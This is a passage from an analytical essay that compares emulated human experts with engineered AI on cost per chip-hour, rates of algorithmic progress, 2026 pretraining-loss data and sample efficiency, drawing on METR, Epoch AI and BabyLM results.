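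Without such a score, more opinions can make an answer worse. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots on Metaculus, the team finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 behind. The organisers could choose the ten best because each bot had a track record on questions with known answers, but nobody has a comparable record for new research directions.

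Some work can't be split up. A long task, as METR uses the term, typically resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A thousand copies that each work for an hour can't replace one mind that keeps track of the problem for a thousand hours. An emulation could do this only if it included plasticity.

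### Why one ratio misleads

The same AI agents can be good at one job and bad at another. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. Which of two engineered AIs scores higher can also depend on the subject. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it in software (164 to 167), according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

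Suppose an AI does 10,000 times as much work per chip-hour as an emulated expert on half of all tasks, and can't do the other half. The average is 5,000 times as much, but that figure is wrong for every individual task and a poor guide to a project that needs both kinds. The AI would finish its half almost at once, but the project wouldn't be done until someone else had finished the rest.

Time horizons have a similar weakness as a measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it tenfold from 30 minutes to five hours. A model with ten times another's horizon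 isn't ten times as capable, and the same would be true of an emulation.

### Where an emulated expert would still do better

If we ignore cost and compare single answers, a faithful emulation of a strong expert would beat current AI at most tasks that depend on deciding what is worth doing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a METR study, included two such tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An emulated expert should do better at both tasks, and also at inventing a training method, choosing a research direction, and finishing a long project that depends on knowledge nobody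 has written down.

The emulation might also do better at tasks that reward practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces a test based on a complex board game, in which AI struggles to learn from experience. An emulated expert could do better only if its plasticity worked.

An emulated human would have no general advantage over an engineered AI at well-specified programming, speeding up code against a clock, or other problems where a computer can check many attempts. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI now solves important open problems in mathematics, so an emulated mathematician couldn't count on giving the better answer. In forecasting, an emulation of one of the four best professionals might still be slightly ahead of any single bot, but emulating a typical professional would gain very little. On routine drafting, the AI could produce thousands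 of versions before the emulation had finished one.

For most of the tasks on which the emulation gives the better answer, hiring a biological expert would get the same answer for about a two-hundredth of the price, and the expert can use the same AI tools.

The list of tasks may soon change. People at OpenAI still criticised their agents' research judgement in interviews for the November report that The Rundown AI describes. They credited humans with the ideas they had sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last.

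## Does algorithmic progress widen the gap?

An H100 bought in 2023 does arithmetic no faster today, but the models that run on it have become much better. A faithful emulation would gain less from new software, because it would always have to think the way one particular brain does. Any comparison between emulations and engineered AI therefore holds only for a certain date, and the faster engineered AI improves, the sooner the comparison goes out of date.

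Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lets a system reach the same performance with less computation. To measure it, researchers choose a level of performance and work out how much computation a model needed to reach it in different years. If reaching that level took 10²¹ operations in one year and a quarter of that two years later, efficiency doubled every year. Nearly all published estimates concern the computation needed to train a model, which can change at a very different rate from the computation needed to run it.

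### Estimates from a decade of models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's error in predicting Wikipedia articles and other standard texts. Newer models usually had more weights and more training text as well as better designs, so the researchers had to separate these effects. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error *L* from its number of weights *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training text:

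*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *E* is the error that no model can avoid, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. They then let each weight and each token count for a little more every year, as if newer models were larger than they were, and fitted the growth rates to the data. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

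From 2014 to 2023, that adds up to a gain of about 22,000 times. But no comparison in the dataset shows a gain close to that large, and Ho and colleagues warned that some innovations might do little for small models. They also couldn't tell whether the gains came from models using data better or from developers finding better data. Later experiments addressed both problems.

### Gains that grow with the training budget

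Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient at the smallest scale. Adding published estimates for the ones they couldn't test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76 times, still far short of 22,000.

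Most of the missing progress seems to come from two changes that help large models much more than small ones. One was the replacement of the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, by the transformer, which can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the trend implies a factor of 352. The other change was a better rule for dividing a training budget between more weights and more text, which adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. The remaining innovations add 2.6:

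352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

This works out to a doubling about every 11 months from 2012 to 2023. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had only 29 million weights, but it explains how the gains could be large in the historical data and small in the experiments.

Some of the measured progress therefore came from old ideas that produced larger gains as budgets grew, and this part would stop if budgets stopped growing. The measured rate also depends on what the new models are compared with. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of ever larger modern models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers of the same size, the same models are always twice as efficient, so they show no improvement. Predicting when AI will overtake an emulation requires the rate of progress relative to today's models, and a rate measured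 against LSTMs could be much too high.

Companies may avoid most of this problem by measuring progress over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. If the company tries its new methods on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The growth in budget therefore exaggerates the progress, but not by much. Davidson is guessing at how companies calculate their progress, and wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

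### Better data or better models?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (September 2026) separated progress due to recipes for building models from progress due to training text, which the earlier analysis had combined. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe and one public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

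At the largest budget, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as 12.0 times as much computation, and improvements in models had the same effect as 3.7 times as much. The two were mostly independent. If the factors can be multiplied, the total is about 44 times in six years, or a doubling every 13 months.

The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. By 2025, dataset builders were drawing on the whole web and training separate programs to pick out the most useful pages. These changes would not help an emulation, which gets its knowledge from one person's life.

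Data quality may matter less for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to spare for junk data, while a large one can absorb nearly everything and still learn from the good parts. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure. Progress from data could also stall, because there is only one internet to filter. They didn't test whether text written by AI can replace new human text.

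### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

Companies had rarely published evidence about their largest models until November 2026, when OpenAI released a record of its pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it further to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. Give the model "I really like" and note the probability it assigns to the actual next word, "chocolate". Do this for every token in a text the model has not seen, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average them:

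loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

OpenAI calls the result log-perplexity. Reversing the logarithm gives the probability that the model typically assigns to the right token. The losses in the table are OpenAI's, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
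| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

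The simplest of several possible explanations is a flaw in the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects such a flaw, and that OpenAI admits its set of test text is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could distort comparisons with its early models. But it made that change with GPT-4o in 2024, so the change can't easily account for a break in 2026.

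OpenAI may also have used more computation for training. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models around it largely because it was bigger. As Raschka notes, the chart plots loss against date and leaves out training computation, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from better methods. If more computation alone explained the fall, however, it would have had to grow very quickly, because under a scaling law each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last.

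A third possibility is that several years of postponed improvements arrived together. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company made most of its progress in the later stages of training. If its researchers kept finding better pretraining methods then but didn't use them in a major model, the first models to include them would show all the gains at once. The loss would fall more slowly again once the backlog ran out.

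Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this, but Anthropic's record is consistent with it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives Anthropic's own loss curve. The shape of that curve can be compared with OpenAI's, but the values can't, because the companies use different test text. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That would fit the explanation, since a company with no backlog would not show a sudden catch-up.

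AI itself may also have sped up the research. METR examined this from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

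### Loss and capability

Loss doesn't measure a large part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts problems and developers' software rewards its successes. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models with almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

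Capability scores also sped up at a different time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures became two to three times as fast with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. These three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

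METR's findings at Anthropic can be read another way. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about the same factor, when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If so, Anthropic's acceleration might owe little to AI researchers. But reinforcement learning can't explain the fall in pretraining loss, which it doesn't affect.

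The capability indices show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll describes METR researchers' tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If so, a model can score better by making good use of a longer answer, even if it doesn't predict text any better. This matters for an equal-hardware comparison because every extra token takes chip time.

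### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run?

Work per chip-hour counts only the chips that a mind occupies while it works. Training is a separate cost, paid once and shared among all the copies. Running a model takes about 2 × *N* operations per token, while the usual approximation for training it is

6 × *N* × *D* operations

A method that lets a model learn from half as much text halves the compute needed to train the model but doesn't change the compute needed to run it. A method that achieves the same quality with half as many weights halves both.

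Developers can also make training less efficient on purpose to reduce the compute needed to run a model. Suppose that a model with 100 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens performs as well as one with 50 billion weights trained on 6 trillion. The smaller model takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train instead of 1.2 × 10²⁴, but running it takes half as many operations per token, a saving of 100 billion. It therefore makes up for the extra training after 6 trillion tokens. At the 168 billion output tokens a day that DeepSeek reported for its service in early 2025, this would take 36 days. According to Patel and Han, developers of the leading models overtrain them by up to 100 times relative to what would minimize training compute.

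Reasoning has the opposite effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, but these models take substantially more computation to run. Whether the switch increases work per chip-hour depends on the task. Suppose a reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens per answer as an older model and gets 90% of answers right. It produces 85% fewer correct answers per chip-hour if the older model got 60% right, but 90 times as many if the older model got one in a thousand right.

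The price of using AI is a rough guide to its running cost. A commonly quoted figure is that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by about 90% a year, which would mean that work per dollar doubles every 3.6 months. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which would also help an emulation, and some from companies accepting lower profits. Prices can even change when the model doesn't. Over two days in November 2026, overfeed.news listed a two-thirds increase in the output price of one model from the Chinese developer Qwen and a cut of more than half in the price of another.

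*Intelligence per Watt* estimates slower progress when gains from better chips are excluded. In two years, better models raised accuracy per watt 3.1-fold, doubling it about every 15 months. This probably understates progress, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and a model that solves problems no earlier model could solve may raise the average only slightly. The study also covered only small models. The true doubling time for work per chip-hour is probably between 3.6 and 15 months, and may vary a lot between tasks.

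### How long would catching up take?

If an engineered AI does only 1/*G* as much work per chip-hour as an emulation, and its running efficiency doubles every *T* months, it catches up after

*t* = *T* × log₂(*G*)

If the emulation doesn't improve, each doubling of the engineered AI's algorithmic efficiency halves the gap. A 100-fold gap then takes 6.6 doublings to close, and a 10,000-fold gap takes 13.3, or twice as long.

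| Doubling time of AI's efficiency | AI trails by 100 times | AI trails by 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (price falls 90% a year) | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 8 months (the 2024 estimate for training) | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 15 months (accuracy per watt) | 8.3 years | 16.6 years |

The middle row assumes that running efficiency improves as fast as training efficiency did in Ho and colleagues' data, which nobody has shown.

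An AI that can do a task at all will rarely be 100 times less productive than an emulation on the same hardware. Suppose an emulation on 40,000 chips produces one good result an hour, so each result takes 40,000 chip-hours. To trail by a factor of 100, an AI would have to use 4 million chip-hours per result, which would cost $8 million at $2 per chip-hour. An AI that used 100 chip-hours per attempt and succeeded only once in 100 attempts would use 10,000 chip-hours per success. It would be four times as productive as the emulation, as long as someone could easily recognise the success.

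So on most tasks, AI either leads already or can't do the work. If it can't do the work, *G* has no finite value and the formula gives no date. The important question is then when AI will first succeed, and efficiency trends on tasks it can already do are weak evidence about that. The capability scores are better evidence, but they mostly cover programming and mathematics. The remaining human advantages, such as choosing a research direction, are in areas where answers are much harder to check.

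Where AI already leads, the same trend increases the lead. A lead of *G* grows after *t* months to

*G* × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Two more years of algorithmic progress would widen a 10,000-fold lead to about 30,000-fold if efficiency doubles every 15 months, 80,000-fold if it doubles every 8 months, and a million-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Algorithmic progress could slow if training budgets stop growing or good data runs out. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on computing could slow it substantially. But Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations each, far less than outsiders had assumed. This suggests that at least one leading company has needed less growth in computing than people thought. Even if progress stopped completely, engineered AI would keep its lead unless emulations became more efficient.

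### Can emulation software keep up?

Emulation software would improve too. Programmers could write faster code, store synapses in less memory and use event-driven simulation. AI agents might do much of this work, since a computer can time the new code and check that it behaves like the old. If an emulation's efficiency doubled every *T*ₑ months, the AI would need longer to catch up:

*t* = log₂(*G*) / (1/*T* − 1/*T*ₑ)

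An AI that started 100-fold behind an emulation and doubled every 8 months would catch up in 4.4 years if the emulation did not improve, but would take 8.9 years if the emulation doubled every 16 months. If the emulation improved as fast as the AI, the AI would never catch up.

But an emulation can't keep improving at that rate indefinitely. When developers replaced LSTMs with transformers, they discarded the old algorithm and kept only the goal of predicting text. The builders of an emulation have to keep the brain's algorithm, unless they are willing to alter the mind they copied. They can simulate the cells with less computation, but the steps the cells carry out stay the same.

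Programmers could shrink the reference emulation's hardware by a factor of about 20 at most, if they somehow cut storage to one byte per synapse. Its memory would then fit on about 2,100 H100s instead of 44,000. Storing even less wouldn't help much, because the neurons' arithmetic needs about 2,300 H100s anyway. Neuroscientists might lower the arithmetic requirement by showing that simpler neuron models are faithful enough, but better code alone would not.

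If *V* is the largest factor by which better code can improve the emulation, the AI's catch-up time is at most

*T* × log₂(*G* × *V*) = *T* × log₂(*G*) + *T* × log₂(*V*)

The second term is the longest delay that better emulation software can cause. With *V* = 20, it is 4.3 doublings, which take about 16 months if AI's efficiency doubles every 3.6 months, just under three years if it doubles every 8 months, and about five and a half years if it doubles every 15 months. In the 100-fold example, the wait would be at most 7.3 years instead of 8.9. If AI is already 10,000 times as productive, perfect emulation code would cut its lead to 500-fold, and AI would return to a 10,000-fold lead after 4.3 doublings.

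An emulated person could still get better at a job by practising it. If people need far less practice than AI needs training, an emulation might do well at new kinds of work despite this inefficiency.

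## Would learning from little data make up the difference?

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving systems, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training. People seem to have much higher sample efficiency than engineered AI, meaning that they perform better after the same amount of experience. An emulation would share this advantage if its synapses changed as a living brain's do. But each hour of its practice would cost about $40,000, so training it could still be expensive even if it needed less data.

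### Words and operations in a lifetime

Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day takes in about 210 million words in 18 years. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives a similar figure of about 100 million by age 12. Leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If that means 20 trillion to 200 trillion, a model trains on about 100,000 to a million times as much language as a person takes in by 18.

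The gap in computation is much smaller. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for human thinking, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) comes to

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Companies seldom publish the computation behind their largest training runs, but Faisal's account of Anthropic's 2026 models put most of them below 10²⁶ operations.

| | A person | A leading AI model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
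| Language | 2 × 10⁸ words by adulthood | 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Computation | 10²⁴ operations in thirty years | about 10²⁶ operations | 100 |

A training run ten times as large would raise the computation ratio to 1,000, still far below the data ratio. The estimate of the brain's computation could also be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If thinking takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thirty-year-old has used as much computation as the AI model. If it takes 10¹³ FLOP/s, the model has used 10,000 times as much as the person, which is still less than the data ratio.

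By these numbers, a brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations for every word it takes in, roughly 600 to 6,000 times as many as an AI model performs per word in training. Much of that computation is for seeing, moving and other things unrelated to the words. Still, people may need fewer words partly because they do more computation on each one. If so, AI companies might be able to get the same efficiency by using more chips.

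### Is the comparison fair?

The ratio of 100,000 or more compares only how much each learner reads. A model that has read 20 trillion tokens also knows more languages, case law and chemistry than any person, so some of the extra data went into learning a wider range of subjects. It would be better to compare how much data each learner needs to reach the same ability.

Children also learn from much more than words. They see, touch and move, and they hear the word "dog" while looking at a dog. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that this experience, converted into tokens as a multimodal model would count them, plausibly matches or exceeds the training data of a leading AI model. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates the same experience at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The two estimates differ by at least a factor of a hundred because there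 is no agreed way to convert a second of vision into tokens.

The amount of sensory data may not matter much. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are just as capable wherever sight isn't needed. Most sensory data therefore can't be essential to intelligence. Blind children can still act, ask questions and receive corrections. Another reader of the essay points out that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model in pretraining is given whatever text comes next.

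Evolution gave people a head start too, but it can't have handed down much knowledge directly. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so each holds two bits:

3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits / 8 = 750 million bytes

The human genome holds 750 megabytes for the whole body, at two bits per letter. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes, which corresponds to a full byte per letter. It estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights. Even at one byte per weight, one of these models would fill more than 6,000 genomes of 750 megabytes each. The essay suggests that evolution instead found good settings for learning, including what the brain treats as success or error.

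A small genome can still greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. A rule that an object remains the same object when it moves would take up very little space, but a learner without it might need thousands of examples to discover it. The genome's size limits how many facts evolution could store, but it is a poor measure of how much experience the stored rules replace.

### Training on a child's share of words

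The BabyLM Challenge removes most of the difference in data by giving models about as much text as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth edition, which allows 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, and adds a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants can repeat text until the model has trained on ten times the word limit. As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, the rules don't limit how much computation entrants use, so a team can try to make up for missing data with more computation.

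Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the scores for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026 in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. The overall score is the average of nine measures, seven of language ability and two of how closely a model resembles human readers and learners. Their own model scored highest, at 42.25, and the best model from any other team scored 41.80. These figures aren't percentages of English understood, because the nine measures use different scales. Three of the tests are easier to interpret, and the table gives the range of scores on each for ten leading entries.

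| Test | What the model has to do | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer "the keys are" to "the keys is", and similar pairs | 67–73% | 50% |
| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 36–41% | 37.5% |
| Entity Tracking | Work out where things are after several moves | 17–29% | 20% |

The last figure assumes five possible answers per question, as in the 2025 version of the test. The models have learned a good deal of grammar but almost no physical common sense, and they track objects poorly.

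They have also had very little to learn from. A child who hears 2,000 words an hour hears 10 million in less than a year, and a one-year-old can't answer written questions about physics. The 100-million-word track is a fairer comparison with an older child. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the track's best BLiMP score by May 2026 was 80.75%.

Grammar seems to be where current methods come closest to human efficiency. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words about matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on vastly more, on the grammar benchmark BLiMP. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, even the best models still scored below both people and Llama. A study by Askari and colleagues, which won an award from the challenge's organisers, found that models trained on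 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

Progress has been uneven. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the baseline, a version of the previous year's winner. The most successful 2026 model in the smaller track came from Qiushi Engine, an AI research system at Zhejiang University that designed and ran its own experiments. Its second model improved on its first by only 0.23 points, but this shows that AI is already doing research on how to make AI learn from less data.

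Engineered AI needs so much text partly because, with current methods, models have to train on a huge amount of it before they can learn quickly from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing models by asking them questions in a prompt, as people do with chatbots, instead of first training them further on each task. They concluded that the models had seen too little text to develop reliable in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. They cite earlier work that found the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times as many words as a person takes in by adulthood.

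### Trading computation for data

A company that has run out of text but has plenty of chips can train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which training on the same text for up to four passes was nearly as good as training on new text, but further passes quickly became less useful. Eventually the model starts memorising the text, and its predictions on new text get worse.

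Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for better ways to use the extra computation. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be about as much language as a person gets by adulthood. They first reduced memorisation with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, and found that the best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Separate models tend to pick up different patterns, so this ensemble predicts better than any single model in it.

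| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Equivalent amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, tuned | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Ensembles as well, unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last two rows extrapolate to infinite computation. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion weights and did as well as standard training would with 3.75 times as much data. They also trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit with an eighth of the weights. An AI trained this way would need extra computation mainly during training, and could run with no more computation than before.

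A fivefold gain is useful to a company that is running out of text, but the gap with people is at least 100,000-fold. By the usual approximation for training, the experiment's five-model ensemble used roughly 7 × 10¹¹ operations for each token in its small collection of text, while a brain performs about 4,000 times as many for each word it takes in. But the extrapolation suggests that more computation alone wouldn't close the gap, because even an infinite amount, used in the same way, would raise the gain only from 3.75 to 5.17.

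The scaling law that predicts a model's error leads to a similar conclusion about size. In that formula, *A*/*N*^*α* is the error from having too few weights and *B*/*D*^*β* the error from having too little data. An infinitely large model would have none of the first kind, so it could tolerate more of the second and still match the original model's total error. For a model that made the best use of its training computation, the data could shrink by a factor of

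(1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*)

With the exponents of the widely used Chinchilla scaling law, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, this is about 8.5. *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds it to ten and concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". This is a reasonable reading, but the constants depend on the training method. Kim and colleagues found an exponent of 1.02 for model size instead of 0.34 after carefully tuning the weight decay, and a better method could change the curve again.

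*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that several changes together will bring AI much closer to people's sample efficiency. Models could have more weights, use more of what they already know, and practise inside a learned model of the world. Most of these changes would require more computation to train the model, run it, or both. Byrnes agrees that the brain learns in ways that current AI doesn't, but suspects that the missing algorithms would need very little hardware. In that case, a breakthrough would make engineered AI both better at learning and cheaper. If the essay is right, better learning would reduce AI's cost advantage over an emulation, though AI could lose much of that advantage and still be cheaper.

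### Learning something new

Whether the comparison with childhood is fair hardly matters for judging an emulation. The emulation would start with everything an adult knows, including whatever evolution contributed, and its owners would not have to pay for any of that learning. An engineered model also starts with its training already done. It is more useful to compare how much more experience each needs to learn a new job.

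A language model can learn some things from its prompt without changing its weights. For example, it can often sort an invoice by a company's own system after seeing a few that are already sorted. But what it learns this way has to fit in the prompt and doesn't last beyond it. Lasting skills require further training, which is much less efficient. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts for each skill to produce examples and grading guides. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. The essay argues that evolution can't explain this part of the gap, since an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language.

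Companies may use more data than a model needs, however. Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, trained with several passes over 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. Training in the usual way on 73 billion tokens gave 39.2%. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain came from better training settings that they didn't apply to the larger run, so a well-tuned comparison would probably show a smaller one. Even 4 billion tokens is about 20 times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood.

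Some of the human advantage in unfamiliar games comes from prior knowledge. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then removed the clues that players normally rely on. They disguised ladders and platforms, replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, and turned the game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way. When they hid the main visual clues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and explored almost at random. An AI agent on a smaller version of the game was largely unaffected by several of these changes because it had never used the clues.

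People therefore learned the original game quickly largely because they already knew about ladders, keys and falling. A reader of the essay cites a related result in which a program with built-in assumptions about objects, physics and goals learned Atari-style games from almost as little play as people. The program wasn't a deep learning system, as a reply to that comment points out, so it doesn't show that today's networks could do the same. But together the two experiments suggest that an emulation would learn fastest where human assumptions hold. It would have much less advantage in tasks such as finding patterns in data with thousands of variables, where ordinary intuition is little help.

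Current models still struggle to learn from experience in Epoch AI's board-game test, but some AI systems need less real experience because they practise in their own model of a game. Byrnes objects to counting such a system as sample-efficient if it plays 100 real games and millions of imagined ones. The objection is fair if the aim is to understand how brains learn. But for getting a job done, imagined games are just computation, and an engineered AI has more cheap computation available than an emulation does.

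Driving illustrates the disagreement. Byrnes points out that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argues that companies would already do this if they could, because it would be much easier than their current methods. The essay replies that a large enough system might be too big for a car's computer. It gives about a 60% chance that a greatly scaled-up version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. Two years is more than 17,000 hours, several hundred times what a teenager needs, so even on this optimistic estimate, people are still well ahead at learning to drive.

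### The missing rules of plasticity

An emulation would have the advantage of learning from little data only if it reproduced long-term plasticity. The reference models leave plasticity out, although including it would add only modestly to the arithmetic. The main obstacle is that nobody knows the rules of plasticity well enough to reproduce them.

A brain scan shows how strong a synapse was when the person died, as far as strength can be inferred from shape, but not how that strength would have changed the next day. Two synapses of the same size could respond differently to the same experience because the molecules inside them differ. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopes can trace the wiring but reveal little about a synapse's receptors or the chemicals it uses. They also say that inferring what neurons do from their structure alone is an unsolved problem.

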